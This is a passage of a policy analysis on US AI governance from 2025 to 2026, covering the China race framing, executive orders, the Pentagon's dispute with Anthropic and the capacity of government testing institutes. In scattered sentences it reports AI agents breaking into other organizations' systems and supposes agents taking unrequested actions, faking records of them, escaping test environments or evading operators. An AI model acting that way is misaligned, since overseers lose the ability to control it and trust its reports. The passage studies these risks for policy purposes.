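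Now a developer persuades her that China is close behind, and she values the lost time at 25 units. Her threshold rises to 5 percent. If she puts the chance of failure at 3 percent, she would have tested the model before but will now allow its release without testing, although her estimate hasn't changed. Talk of a race with China can therefore weaken the response to loss of control without making loss of control seem less likely. It can also make testing look less useful. If a Chinese company would soon release an equally dangerous model, holding back the American one would prevent less harm.

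But rivalry can also make officials more cautious. Those who expect China to steal a model, or to use a released one to attack American networks, have more reason to examine it first.

A company selling a model to an agency has to claim that the model is both capable and reliable. The first claim raises officials' estimate of how much harm a failure could do, and the second lowers their estimate of how likely a failure is, so the net effect on their estimate of the risk could go either way. Capability is easier for them to check, because a demonstration can show that a model writes good software but not that it will behave reliably over months of unsupervised work.

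A company's warnings of catastrophe usually raise concern, but they can also advertise its product. Anthropic said that Mythos was too dangerous to release, and many organizations then wanted it. On June 2, 2026, the company said it had extended access to another 150 organizations (O'Brien, *Trump killed his own AI order, then quietly signed another one*, 2026). Some cybersecurity experts thought the fears of unchecked hacking were overstated (Reuters, in The Standard, *Trump postpones AI executive order, cites need to compete with China*, 2026). Officials who suspect a sales pitch may discount a warning that is true.

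### What developers told the White House in March 2025

Early in 2025 the White House asked the public what a national AI Action Plan should include. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google were among those that responded, according to Just Security. The submissions from OpenAI and Anthropic, sent within a week of each other, show how each company presented China and the dangers of AI to the White House.

OpenAI (2025) opened its letter with a quotation about "America's global dominance" from Trump's January order. Chris Lehane, the company's head of global affairs, wrote that the Chinese Communist Party was determined to overtake the United States by 2030. He cited R1, a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, as proof that the American lead was narrowing, though he judged R1 at best equal to several American models.

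OpenAI justified most of its requests by pointing to this rivalry. The company wanted to keep training on copyrighted material, because Chinese developers would probably use the same material. It wanted agencies to adopt AI faster, because China's government was doing so. It also wanted relief from state laws, which it said were easier to enforce against American companies than Chinese ones. Platformer's *America crafts an AI action plan* criticized technology companies for using DeepSeek's success to push for controversial policies.

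OpenAI also proposed that companies could volunteer to keep the government informed about risks and capabilities, and that agencies could test models on secure federal premises. In return, the companies would get protection from state rules on the security of frontier models. OpenAI's example of such a rule was SB 1047, a California bill that the governor had vetoed in 2024 and that would have required developers to be able to shut their models down completely. OpenAI was therefore offering officials more information in exchange for blocking a kind of law that dealt partly with control of the models. Its examples of security risks that the government could help with were cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction and Chinese economic espionage, all of which involve human wrongdoers.

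Anthropic (2025) also wrote of strengthening "America's dominance", but used its forecasts to ask for more government capacity. It expected AI systems to match Nobel Prize winners in most disciplines by late 2026 or early 2027. A summary, *Anthropic's submission to the White House's RFI on AI policy*, says the company wanted a stronger AI Safety Institute, tighter export controls and security standards for AI laboratories. It also wanted 50 gigawatts of new power capacity, about 4 percent of the American total. Its warning about biology drew attention. Anthropic's tests showed its Claude 3.7 Sonnet model getting better at supporting parts of biological weapons development, eWeek's *Anthropic Warns White House* reports. Transformer's *What AI companies want from Trump* found that the company stressed the risks but proposed nothing particularly stringent.

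OpenAI and Anthropic both told the White House that very powerful AI was close. In response, OpenAI wanted the government to clear obstacles, while Anthropic wanted it to learn to test models. They mostly emphasized the dangers of misuse and theft, which fit the concerns of an administration worried about foreign enemies. An official who relied on these submissions would have had little reason to think that a model might attack something on its own.

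The plan, published in July 2025 as *Winning the Race* (AGORA, *2025 AI Action Plan*, 2025), treated control as a research problem. It recommended a DARPA-led program on AI control and on interpretability, the study of why a model produces a given answer. One reason it gave was that unpredictable systems are hard to use in defense. A government that wants to buy AI therefore has its own reason to care whether the AI obeys, and in this case that interest raised the priority of control.

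Anthropic welcomed the AI Action Plan and said that many of its recommendations reflected the company's submission. It also said that strict export controls and transparency standards for developers were still missing, and that both were necessary for American leadership. The administration may already have wanted the same things as Anthropic, and companies tend to fit their submissions to a president's stated views, so the overlap does not prove that the company changed anyone's mind. The submissions were also only part of the contact between companies and officials. OpenAI's Lehane told Fox Business that the administration had been "incredibly accessible" (*OpenAI lays out key proposals for Trump admin AI Action Plan*).

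### The canceled signing of May 21

The drafting of Executive Order 14409 gives better evidence, because a leaked draft can be compared with the signed text. After Anthropic announced Mythos in April 2026, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and the chair of the Federal Reserve called in Wall Street's chief executives to warn them about it. White House staff then spent several weeks working on the order, with substantial input from the industry.

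David Sacks had left his White House post by then but still advised Trump. Three senior officials briefed him on the draft in the week of the signing, according to a Washington Post account published in Mint, *Musk, Zuckerberg and Sacks called Trump*. He said he could live with it but wanted a shorter review period. On Wednesday, May 20, the White House invited the leaders of OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta and Microsoft to a ceremony the next afternoon. *AI Governance by Phone Call* (Frazier and Rozenshtein, 2026) reports that staff canceled it about three hours beforehand, when some executives were already on planes.

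Accounts agree that Sacks called Trump and objected. He argued that companies would feel forced to use a voluntary review, that the review might slow even small updates, and that a later president could use it as a weapon. Officials replied that the order did not cover minor updates and would not bind a later president. Sacks also said that long reviews could let China take the lead. Some officials cited China in favor of a review, warning that without one, China could use newly released models to attack American infrastructure.

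Who else persuaded Trump is in dispute. The Post and Axios' *Anti-"doomer" feedback derails Trump's AI executive order* (2026) reported that Elon Musk of xAI and Mark Zuckerberg of Meta spoke to him before the cancellation. Musk called this false and said Trump spoke to him only after declining to sign. Meta said the same of Zuckerberg, according to The Standard's *Who killed Trump's AI order*. Politico's explanation for the cancellation, repeated in Gizmodo's *Here’s the Executive Order on AI That Gave Trump Cold Feet*, is that some chief executives could not attend and planned to send deputies.

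Trump gave the lead over China as his reason, telling reporters that he did not want anything to "get in the way of that lead" and that the order could have been a "blocker". Tech Policy Press objected that the draft did not fit this description because it would not have required any company to submit a model. A source told Axios that Trump "just hates regulation", in which case Sacks gave him a reason to do what he already wanted.

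The industry was divided over the order. OpenAI supported it, according to Semafor, while the opponents found allies at the National Economic Council and among the Vice President's staff. An official who listened to Sacks could think that developers saw the review as a threat, which is the opposite of what they would have heard from OpenAI.

### What changed before Trump signed

News reports disagreed about how long the government would have had each model under the May draft. The New York Times reported 14 to 90 days before public release, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Trump Cancels Cybersecurity-Focused AI Executive Order Hours Before Signing* (2026). SiliconANGLE's *Trump delays AI executive order after tech industry pushback* (2026) reported at least 90 days, and Politico reported up to 90.

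The draft that Gizmodo printed in full confirms Politico's account. A developer would have given the government access "for a period of up to 90 days" before releasing the model to "other trusted partners". Ninety days was therefore a maximum, with no minimum, and the period ended with the release to partners, as it does in the signed order. According to The Standard, the 14 days in some reports was the limit that technology companies wanted, which may be how the number got into the Times' range.

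The order that Trump signed on June 2 is nearly the same document. The Federal Register text has two substantive changes, the same two that BGR (2026), a Washington lobbying firm, lists. The maximum fell from 90 days to 30, and the drafters added the Secretary of Commerce to the line of consultation, above the director of NIST. The other changes are minor rewording.

*Trump dodges AI rules for now with latest executive order* (Axios, 2026) cites a source who said that Sacks had secured the shorter window and kept the framework voluntary, and that he and a White House economic official had pushed for the ban on mandatory licensing. But the framework in the May draft was already voluntary, and the draft banned mandatory licensing in the same words as the order Trump signed. If Sacks won those points, he did so before he helped stop the ceremony. The cancellation gained him at most the cut in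 the window from 90 days to 30.

That was less than the industry had asked for. Sean Cooksey, a BGR managing director and former counsel to Vice President Vance, called the result a minor win for technology companies and thought Sacks had lost the larger argument. According to WIRED's *This Is How Trump Finally Signed the AI Executive Order*, Susie Wiles, the White House chief of staff, had revived the order with Bessent and the National Cyber Director. Executives at several of the largest AI companies helped by telling the administration that models were only getting more powerful and that the White House could not put off an order forever. Trump approved the text on the night of June 1, once he felt enough of the industry accepted 30 days.

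WIRED also reports that Bessent had been waiting for the order before exploring a similar framework with China, so for 12 days the fear of losing a race with China also held up an attempt to talk to China about the danger.

Despite these changes, the government would measure hacking skill under both versions. Press accounts of the quarrel describe arguments over hackers, delay, licensing and China, and hardly mention the possibility that a model might act against its own operators. Talk of a race with China is not the only reason for this, since officials were responding to Mythos, whose hacking skill had alarmed them.

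### Sacks's charge of fear-mongering

Sacks has accused Anthropic of using fear to capture regulators. He was milder about Mythos on his podcast in May, accepting that concern about such models was legitimate and that the country needed defenses. But he said that "AI ideologues or doomers" were using Mythos to build "permanent new infrastructure in Washington". He also said that requiring government approval before release would solve a problem that didn't exist, since companies were already holding such models back.

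The companies that supported the order said they were responding to what their models could do. Anthropic called the signed version an important step in strengthening American leadership. OpenAI's Lehane wanted safety frameworks to come from democratic institutions "informed by technical expertise". Sacks could still object, since that expertise would come largely from the companies.

The order does not fit the charge of capture well. Frazier and Rozenshtein point out that a company that takes part releases its models later than one that does not, and that Anthropic, whose model had caused widespread alarm, would have been among the first to wait. The order also set no fee or license that could keep small rivals out. They do warn that letting officials help choose the trusted partners could favor some companies over others, but that advantage would fall far short of a licensing system. Juan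 Londoño of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, feared that the government could use its discretion against Anthropic, which was then fighting the administration in court.

People with no AI company to protect also asked for stricter rules. Days before the planned signing, Steve Bannon, a longtime Trump ally, and more than 60 other conservatives urged the President to require testing of the most advanced models. Their letter is evidence against the idea that Anthropic invented the concern in Washington, though it does not show that the danger is real.

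Sacks was right that Anthropic had kept Mythos from the public, but his argument about restraint required officials to trust that every company would do the same with every later model, and to rely on those companies to tell them when one did not. Frazier and Rozenshtein add that without an agreed process the government would still get access to models, but through back channels and on terms outsiders could not see. They think a government that refuses a modest procedure now is likely to overreact after a serious attack.

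These are the better grounds for criticizing race talk. The senators in Leach's hearings treated AI development as something nobody could stop, and an official who believes this will see a review as a delay that achieves nothing. The critics' case would be stronger with examples of officials who set aside evidence of a control problem because of China, but the published record of the May dispute contains none.

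### Developers ask to slow down

By September, the companies' own agents had broken into other people's systems, and some executives changed their message. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, proposed in a September 12 essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, that outside evaluators work inside AI companies, that the industry coordinate how fast it moves, and that governments cooperate globally. The news agency ANI reported that Sam Altman of OpenAI agreed on the need to pace the frontier, and that Musk wrote "Dario is right".

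Trump refused, saying the only guardrail AI needed was a strong and smart president, Axios reported in mid-September. Two weeks later he promised never to "stifle" AI and said the country was "not going to be putting on brakes", according to the Associated Press and CBS News.

A developer that cared only about sales would be unlikely to ask the government to let it sell less, so the appeal deserves more weight than a routine warning. But part of it required little of the companies. The only step Anthropic committed to taking on its own was bringing in outside evaluators, which OpenAI promised to match. Slowing down depended on what everyone else did. An agreed pace could also suit the leading companies, because rivals would be less likely to catch up. The commitment on evaluators is a more useful test of sincerity, because officials will be able to see whether the companies let them in and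 what they allow them to publish.

Zuckerberg implied that an industry-wide slowdown was unnecessary, and his own proposal, a voluntary accord, was more successful. *‘This is a start’: Zuckerberg drafted the Trump AI accord* (Stan, 2026) summarizes reports that he suggested the accord at a state dinner for the Chinese president, Xi Jinping, and then drafted it. Trump and six companies signed it at an event that Microsoft and Amazon attended without signing. *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* (Robles, 2026) reports that the Vice President praised the administration's preference for working with AI companies over regulating them at the same event.

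Developers had some influence on Trump. Sacks's objections in May stopped a ceremony, and a chief executive drafted the accord. But Amodei, Altman and Musk together moved Trump less than they should have if developers simply dictated official views. Both episodes fit a president who already disliked regulation and picked out the industry arguments that agreed with him. On this reading, developers influence policy most easily when they ask the government to do less. The evidence is thin because it comes from two episodes under one unusual president, and much of it from unnamed sources.

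In 2025 OpenAI told the White House that the American lead was narrowing and that burdensome rules would help China. When Altman endorsed a slower pace 18 months later, he was arguing against a view his company had reinforced. By then he had better evidence, from the logs of what OpenAI's agents had done over the summer. But most of it was on the company's servers, so officials deciding between his judgment and Zuckerberg's could check very little of it.

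## Developers as defence suppliers and as a source of danger

Some officials can judge for themselves how a developer's model performs because they use it at work. The Pentagon has been a customer of the developers since 2024, and one of its agencies, the NSA, now decides which of their models qualify for early review. Daily use gives the Pentagon evidence that briefings don't contain, but also a reason to want the models to keep running.

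### What a cleared partnership gives an agency

In a cleared partnership, a developer's models and security-cleared staff work inside classified government settings. Anthropic's is the best documented, because the company sued the Pentagon in 2026 and both sides had to describe their dealings in court records. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) sets out the undisputed facts. American defense and intelligence agencies began using Anthropic's Claude models in 2024. A Pentagon security agency vetted the company for 18 months before granting it a Top Secret clearance. Since March 2025 the Pentagon has used Claude Gov, a family of models for national security users. In July 2025 it signed a two-year agreement with Anthropic, worth up to $200 million, to bring AI into work across the department. Other developers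 signed agreements with the same ceiling that year.

Anthropic delivers a finished model to the Pentagon or to a main contractor. Cloud companies and the Pentagon then test its security and evaluate it with prompts that resemble real work, comparing its answers with a baseline and with what people would answer. Anthropic does not run or supervise these tests. Once deployed, the model stays the same until a new one replaces it. Anthropic cannot alter it, shut it down or see what users ask it.

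An agency therefore learns a good deal about whether a model is useful, how reliably it does the agency's own tasks, and when it refuses. In 2025 the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) found that the ordinary commercial version of Claude rejected some of the agency's prompts, and Anthropic worked with the government and other companies to fix the problem. Engineers with security clearances can offer similar help on classified work, because they can look at the task that went wrong.

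An agency that uses a model every day learns nothing from that use about the model's training, the developer's internal tests, or how the model would behave under conditions the agency hasn't tried. The company's engineers may know some of this, but the company employs them to make the product work. A security clearance shows whether a company can be trusted with secrets, but little about how its models behave.

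The developer also has limited knowledge of how its model behaves in government use. Claude Gov includes a monitor that gives each prompt a risk score, but Anthropic cannot see the scores and the monitor cannot intervene. If a model began to misbehave on a classified network, the agency would have the records of its use and Anthropic would have the records of its training, and explaining what had happened would require both.

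### Memorandum 11

On June 5, 2026, three days after Executive Order 14409, Trump signed *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (White House, 2026), a directive on AI in national security. It requires the military and intelligence agencies to make the most advanced frontier models broadly available to their staff "without delay" and to ensure that every AI system they adopt is "reliable, robust, steerable, and controllable".

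The memorandum defines steerability as the ability to shape a system's internal behavior so that it pursues given objectives, and controllability as the ability to monitor a system and take corrective action. Together these are close to the opposite of loss of control, so the President has in effect told the agencies not to buy systems they could lose control of. But the requirement applies to systems the agencies adopt, so a model that broke out of its test environment at the developer's offices could still pass if it behaved well in the agency's own evaluation.

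The agencies had 120 days, until October 3, to change their purchasing procedures so they could bring in new models quickly. The NSA and the Director of National Intelligence had the same deadline to submit standard methods for testing AI. The memorandum does not require agencies to wait for those methods before buying models. It replaced a Biden-era memorandum and, according to Small Wars Journal, dropped the earlier requirement for several layers of review before deployment. The Next Web's *Trump orders the military to adopt AI faster* reports that Senator Elizabeth Warren demanded hearings on whether the rush was leaving Americans exposed.

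The government also benefits from being a customer, because an agency that pays for a model can insist on things that CAISI, whose agreements are voluntary, can only request. The Council on Foreign Relations' *What Trump’s National Security AI Memo Gets Right and Leaves Unresolved* points out that the memorandum brings testing inside the government and makes assurance a term of the contract.

The memorandum also directs agencies to ensure that no company can disable a system they depend on, or materially change it without the government's approval. Soldiers should not lose a tool in the middle of an operation because a supplier objects. But this makes the government alone responsible for noticing when a deployed model has gone wrong and stopping it, which requires staff who understand the model.

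### Why a supplier may be hard to treat as a hazard

Critics of close ties between government and industry could draw a pessimistic conclusion from all this. The argument has four premises:

1. The agency needs the product.
2. Managers judge the agency's staff on how quickly they adopt it.
3. The supplier holds the evidence about its dangers.
4. An adverse finding harms the agency's own program.

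If all four are true, the agency will be slow to look for dangers in the product and to act on any it finds, even if everyone involved is honest. Boeing's relationship with the US aviation regulator has prompted similar worries.

The first premise is true of frontier AI in general but much weaker for any one company. According to Adevărul's *Conflictul dintre Pentagon și compania care dezvoltă Claude* (2026), which relays a report by Al Jazeera, the US military used Claude in the January 2026 operation that captured the Venezuelan leader Nicolás Maduro. But the Pentagon has several suppliers, and Memorandum 11 directs it to buy from more than one. It can therefore distrust one developer and still rely on the others if they are sound. Having several suppliers helps much less if the fault comes from training methods that they all share.

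The evidence for the second premise is about institutions, not individual staff. Adoption is the first of the memorandum's four "pillars", and in January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth issued an AI strategy with a passage headed "Out with Utopian Idealism, In with Hard-Nosed Realism". But the memorandum also directs agencies to prioritise research on controllability and holds commanders and agency heads accountable for lawful use. Neither document sets adoption targets for individual employees, so the claim about how managers judge them is an inference. It is plausible because managers would notice a missed deadline within months but may never learn of a danger that nobody tested for.

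The supplier holds only part of the evidence. The Pentagon has better evidence about how Claude performs in military work, while Anthropic has the evidence about training and internal use. Assessing the risk of loss of control depends heavily on Anthropic's evidence. The third premise therefore fails for ordinary reliability but holds for loss of control, the danger that is hardest to see from outside.

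The fourth premise depends on who the fault would harm. Suppose a hidden fault would do 40 units of harm to the agency and 400 to people outside it, and replacing the model would cost the agency 60. Finding the fault would leave everyone 380 units better off in total but the agency 20 units worse off, so an agency that considered only its own losses would prefer not to look for it. If the agency already had a second supplier's model running and could switch for 20 units, it would gain 20 by looking. It would also want to look if the fault mainly threatened its own people, as a targeting error might. The numbers are invented, but the example suggests that a military buyer will be strict about failures on the battlefield and less curious about a model's behavior in the developer's laboratory.

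In 2026 the government twice took drastic action against a company whose models it was using, so the argument needs testing against both cases.

### The Pentagon and Anthropic

Anthropic's agreement with the Pentagon always prohibited using Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or for lethal autonomous warfare, in which AI attacks people without human direction. By January 2026 the terms allowed many other uses, including offensive cyber operations. The two limits existed only in the contract, and Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing them.

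In the fall of 2025 the Pentagon wanted to put Claude on its GenAI.mil platform and asked Anthropic to accept "all lawful uses". The company gave up most of its remaining restrictions but kept two, on surveillance and lethal autonomous warfare. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, explained why in emails to Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief. Anthropic thought that surveillance law had not anticipated what AI makes possible. It also warned that it did not think its own product could yet carry out lethal autonomous warfare reliably. Amodei offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier.

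Hegseth met Amodei on February 24. He praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on February 27 to agree. If it refused, he would either designate it a supply chain risk or invoke the Defense Production Act. The designation would treat Anthropic as a danger to national security and bar it from defense work, while the Act would treat it as essential to national security and compel it to provide Claude without the limits.

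Amodei refused publicly on February 26. The next day Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, giving the Pentagon and others six months to phase it out. Hegseth then announced the designation and barred military contractors from any business with the company. Within hours, OpenAI announced a deal to supply the Pentagon. On March 4 Michael sent Amodei new contract language, writing "I think we are very close here". The next day the Pentagon's chief information officer told its components to remove Anthropic's products from all their systems within 180 days.

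Michael made the formal case for the designation in a four-page memo. He argued that Claude might drift or contain hidden biases, that the Pentagon would be running "a black box controlled by a hostile party", and that Anthropic could disable the model during a war. Every frontier model is a black box, including OpenAI's, and in the memo Anthropic differed from other developers in its conduct in the negotiations and in the press. Taken out of context, though, several of Michael's worries sound like concern about loss of control.

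Anthropic sued in two courts because Hegseth had relied on two different laws. In California, Judge Rita Lin suspended the measures on March 26 and ruled for the company on August 27. She found that Anthropic could not access a model once the Pentagon had installed it, and that the government had conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other black-box model. She also found no explanation in the record of why the Pentagon's own pre-deployment tests would miss hidden biases. In her view, the government had violated the First Amendment by punishing Anthropic for criticizing it. Her judgment canceled the designation under one of the two laws (Lee, Ramsden and Baptista, 2026).

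The appeals court in Washington, D.C., sided with the government on the second law. On April 8 it refused to suspend the designation under that law while fighting continued in Iran. It weighed financial harm to one company against having judges manage the supply of "vital AI technology" in wartime (Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*). At oral arguments in May, Judge Neomi Rao called Claude "a fundamental black box" (Bloomberg Government, *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*). On September 25 the court upheld the designation by two votes to one.

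The government had by then dropped its claim that Anthropic could manipulate Claude Gov after delivery. According to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), the majority found it enough that Anthropic had trained the model and could in theory supply updates. Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War's Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026) adds that the judges relied on evidence that Claude had refused researchers' questions at one agency, and on the Pentagon's fear that a refusal during an operation could cost lives. The judges did not require proof of bad intent.

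The court's reasoning applies beyond this dispute. Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA* (2026) describes the court as locating the risk in how Anthropic trains Claude. The judges thus accepted that training can affect an agency's work even after the developer's access ends, which helps explain why technical dependence matters. They were considering a model that might do too little, such as by refusing a task. An operator notices a refusal at once and can do the job another way. Problems are harder to notice and work around when an agent takes actions that nobody requested and fakes the record of them.

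The NSA, which is part of the Pentagon, kept working with Anthropic while the Pentagon was removing Claude, according to *Trump Takes Hands-Off Approach to AI Cybersecurity in New Order* (2026), a Bloomberg report in Insurance Journal. The work reportedly included Mythos. Michael called Mythos a "separate national security moment" because it is good at finding and repairing security flaws, according to Freedom Bunker's *“Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk* (2026), an account of his CNBC interviews. According to the same article, the military used Anthropic's models in the Iran war after the talks had collapsed.

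On October 13, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, and the government opposed the request on November 18 (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, thought a rehearing was likely because the full court has reversed panels that sided with the executive in three major cases since 2018. For now, the California injunction protects Anthropic from one designation, but the other remains in force, so defense contractors may still have to remove Claude from their work if the Pentagon tells them to.

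### The suspension of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

The other case is the June 12 order that barred foreign nationals from Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5, issued a week after Memorandum 11 and days after the models' launch. CADE's *Anthropic disables Fable 5 and Mythos 5 after US order* (2026) reports that the order covered foreigners inside the United States, including Anthropic's foreign employees, but did not require a general shutdown. SiliconANGLE's *White House forces Anthropic to disable new frontier models* (2026) reports that Anthropic turned the models off for everyone because it could not easily sort its customers by nationality. Its other models stayed available.

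Anthropic understood the technical claim, apparently Amazon's jailbreak report, to be about the safeguards that limit Fable 5's use for tasks such as finding software vulnerabilities. According to Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5*, the company called the problem narrow and said officials had given it no detailed written support for their position. The law firm describes the government's action as the first known American use of export controls of this kind.

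Commerce signed the order, but Transformer attributes the decision to "a war of influence" among people with access to Trump, including David Sacks, Susie Wiles, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and several business leaders. It gives Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick a smaller part. CAISI, which is part of Lutnick's department, seems to have tested the model days before it went offline. Its acting head, Chris Fall, who led the office after the White House dismissed a new director in April, reportedly received a briefing on what the model could do. Transformer found little sign that the tests affected the decision. CAISI no longer publishes its assessments, so outsiders cannot tell whether its results supported or contradicted Amazon's claim.

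The following Monday, Fall held technical meetings with Anthropic and administration officials, so the government's testers joined the discussion after the order was in force. Bessent and Wiles, who had supported early review of new models, pressed Commerce to work with Anthropic on restoring access. Anthropic was later able to continue the Fable line, and 9to5Mac reported the release of an upgraded version, Fable 5.1, on September 1.

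### Hazard status used for other ends

Both cases refute the strongest form of the argument. Being a supplier did not protect Anthropic, and the government acted within days each time. It also accepted harm to its own interests. Trade associations told Judge Lin that the March measures had badly disrupted contractors' work. The Energy Department's nuclear security agency paused work it was funding, because the work involved Claude.

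But the remedies show that officials were mainly afraid of enemies misusing the models and suppliers refusing to cooperate. An order aimed at foreigners makes sense if the danger is that an enemy will use the model for hacking. It does little about a model that might act on its own, which would be just as dangerous with an American user. The March order protected the Pentagon from a supplier that might refuse its requests. But it replaced one company's opaque model with another's, so it would have been an odd response to worries about how frontier models behave unsupervised.

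Michael confirmed this in November. Asked why Anthropic was still a risk, he told CNBC that "they don't want to do the things that we need them to do". By then agents from several developers had broken into other organizations' systems, and he could have cited those incidents as reasons to distrust a supplier.

Writing for the America First Policy Institute, a think tank close to Trump, Thayer (2026) defends the Pentagon in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, arguing that a military cannot plan around a critical supplier that keeps control over lawful uses of its product. That is a good reason to choose another supplier, which Judge Lin accepted the Pentagon was free to do, but it does not show that Claude was more dangerous than the alternatives.

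Neither case proves that officials would have ignored a real control problem. In March and June the public had not yet heard about the summer's break-ins, and officials may have had no evidence of such a problem to act on. In October the NSA, a user of Mythos, helped write the guidance on control incidents, which is the best evidence that a buyer can treat its suppliers' products as a serious hazard. That guidance is voluntary and puts no particular contract at risk. The NSA would face a harder test if it found that a model its own analysts relied on had tried to evade its operators.

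The dispute may also have made such a finding less likely, because it penalized candor. Anthropic told its customer that Claude was not reliable enough for a particular use, and the customer tried to cut the company off from the whole defense industry. In November the same think tank backed the Pentagon in court by citing Anthropic's public statements about the threats that frontier AI poses (Foretek 2026, *'America First' Think Tank Backs Pentagon In Anthropic Fight*). Thirty-eight employees of major AI companies had warned Judge Lin that the designation would discourage debate among the people who understand the technology best. A rival that found a similar weakness in its own model would have good commercial reasons to describe it vaguely or not mention it.

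Congress could reduce this penalty. A defense spending bill for the coming year would forbid the Pentagon to designate an American company as a supply chain risk for declining contract terms, according to *Dispatch from Anthropic v. Department of War Summary Judgment* (2026), an account of a July hearing. But the NSA would still both use frontier models and decide which ones need early review. OpenAI and others in the industry have argued that a civilian agency should evaluate the models instead, Horizon reports. A civilian office would not have missions that depend on the models it tests, though CAISI's part in the June suspension suggests that such an office would also need a say in the decision.

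## Government test institutes and what makes them independent

A civilian testing office avoids the NSA's conflict of interest, but it still depends on developers for access to models and on politicians for funding, and either group can put pressure on it. An institute that resists pressure from developers may still withhold a finding because a minister asked it to.

Independence is easier to judge as six separate properties:

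- Its own money: the budget is large enough for the work and does not come from anyone a bad result would hurt.
- Its own staff: the institute's people can run and interpret a test without the developer's engineers.
- Secure access: a developer cannot take a model away because it dislikes the findings.
- Its own choice of tests: neither developers nor politicians pick the models or the questions.
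- Freedom to publish: the institute can release a result without asking permission.
- Distance from ministers: political leaders cannot interfere with a particular finding or remove the people responsible for it.

| Property | US unit (CAISSI) | UK AISI |
|---|---|---|
| Own money | Weak: $10 million a year, and no law establishes the unit | Strong: roughly $80 million to $90 million a year |
| Own staff | Weak: 20 to 30 people in March 2026, and some have since left | Fairly strong: more than three times as many |
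| Secure access | Weak for closed models, which developers lend voluntarily; strong for models with published weights | The same |
| Choice of tests | Partial: it designs its own tests, but the White House steers it toward Chinese models | Fairly strong: it designs its own tests, but developers decide which unreleased models it gets |
| Freedom to publish | Weak: officials halted its public reports in June 2026 | Partial: it publishes findings, but ministers could stop it |
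| Distance from ministers | Weak: it reports informally to the White House | Weak: it belongs to a ministry, and one of its leaders advises the prime minister |

UK AISI does better than its American counterpart on money, staff and publishing, but it has no more right to see an unreleased model. If developers stopped sending their riskiest models, even an institute with a large budget and complete freedom to publish could report little about them.

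### Money and staff

Published figures for the budget of CAISI, the American institute, differ mainly because some include a loan. Congress gave CAISI $10 million for fiscal 2026, the same as in each of the previous two years, according to FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers*. The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, puts the total at about $15 million because it adds half of a $10 million loan from the Technology Modernization Fund, spread over fiscal 2025 and 2026. Fiscal 2026 ended on September 30, which may be why the Associated Press's *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (2026), published in November, counts only the $10 million from Congress.

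Comparisons with Britain vary for the same reason. The Associated Press says CAISI gets about one-eighth of UK AISI's annual budget, which implies a British figure of about $80 million. Transformer says UK AISI has almost six times as much as CAISI, which implies a little under $90 million if CAISI has $15 million. The two sources roughly agree about Britain but differ over what to count in the United States. *Building AI Readiness in the U.S. Government* (Mahmood, 2026) finds a gap of more than ten to one, but it compares total commitments over several years, which are more than $330 million for Britain and $30 million for the United States.

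Mahmood, writing for the America First Policy Institute, also says CAISI had only 20 to 30 full-time employees in March. If Transformer is right that UK AISI has more than three times as many, UK AISI has more than 60 people by the low estimate and more than 90 by the high one.

The Institute for Progress calculates that the United States would spend $850 million a year on its testing center, CAISI, if it gave the center the same share of the government's budget as Britain gives its own. That figure is a poor guide to what CAISI needs, because testing a model costs about the same in a large country as in a small one.

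### What $84 million would pay for

A better guide is the think tank's estimate that CAISI would need at least $84 million a year to do all its assigned work. The think tank listed the tasks that Trump's AI Action Plan and the Commerce Secretary had given the center, talked to people at evaluation organizations, and compared its staffing estimates with those of bodies such as UK AISI.

About $25 million of that would go to developing tests and standards, $14 million to running tests and following the field, $10 million to sharing results and working with industry and other countries, and $3.5 million to bringing experts into government. The remaining $32 million or so would cover leadership, support staff, overhead, contractors and computing power. The estimate assumes that each technical employee costs about $350,000 a year, including overhead.

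On the think tank's assumptions, only about $6 million of the $84 million would go to computing power, enough for about 14 studies a year the size of the outside investigation into the Hugging Face attack. The estimate predates the summer's incidents. Sayash Kapoor, who studies how to evaluate agents, told the Associated Press that a test that checks only the final result can miss a huge mistake along the way, so testers have to examine every step. The $84 million may be too little if CAISI is to investigate loss of control as well as measure skill.

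The think tank also estimated that a minimal version of the center would cost $26 million. This version could run basic tests for weapons and hacking skill but could not join DARPA's research, which under the AI Action Plan includes AI control. The administration asked Congress for $27 million for fiscal 2027, almost three times the 2026 appropriation. It wanted the extra money for rapid testing of frontier systems, evaluations of Chinese models, and assessments of progress in the United States and abroad. So even this budget would probably leave little for control research.

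### The American unit in 2026

In May, CAISI announced agreements with three more developers, and the announcement disappeared from the Commerce Department's website the same month. White House officials had told CAISI to remove it while they finished Executive Order 14409, according to *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*, a Wall Street Journal report carried by the Hindustan Times.

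The same report says that the week after Trump signed the order, officials including National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross told CAISI to stop publishing its model assessments while agencies put the order into effect. CAISI kept testing models internally. Some officials saw the halt as a bid by Cairncross and his allies for more control over testing. Others were annoyed that the order seemed to give a new group work that CAISI was already doing. Memorandum 11's passage on AI threats named security officials but not CAISI.

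There may have been a good reason for the halt, since a civilian office publishing detailed results on hacking skill could have undermined the order's classified benchmark. But CAISI still published assessments of two Chinese models in July, so officials either exempted foreign models or relaxed the rule for a while. By November the office had stopped publishing research again.

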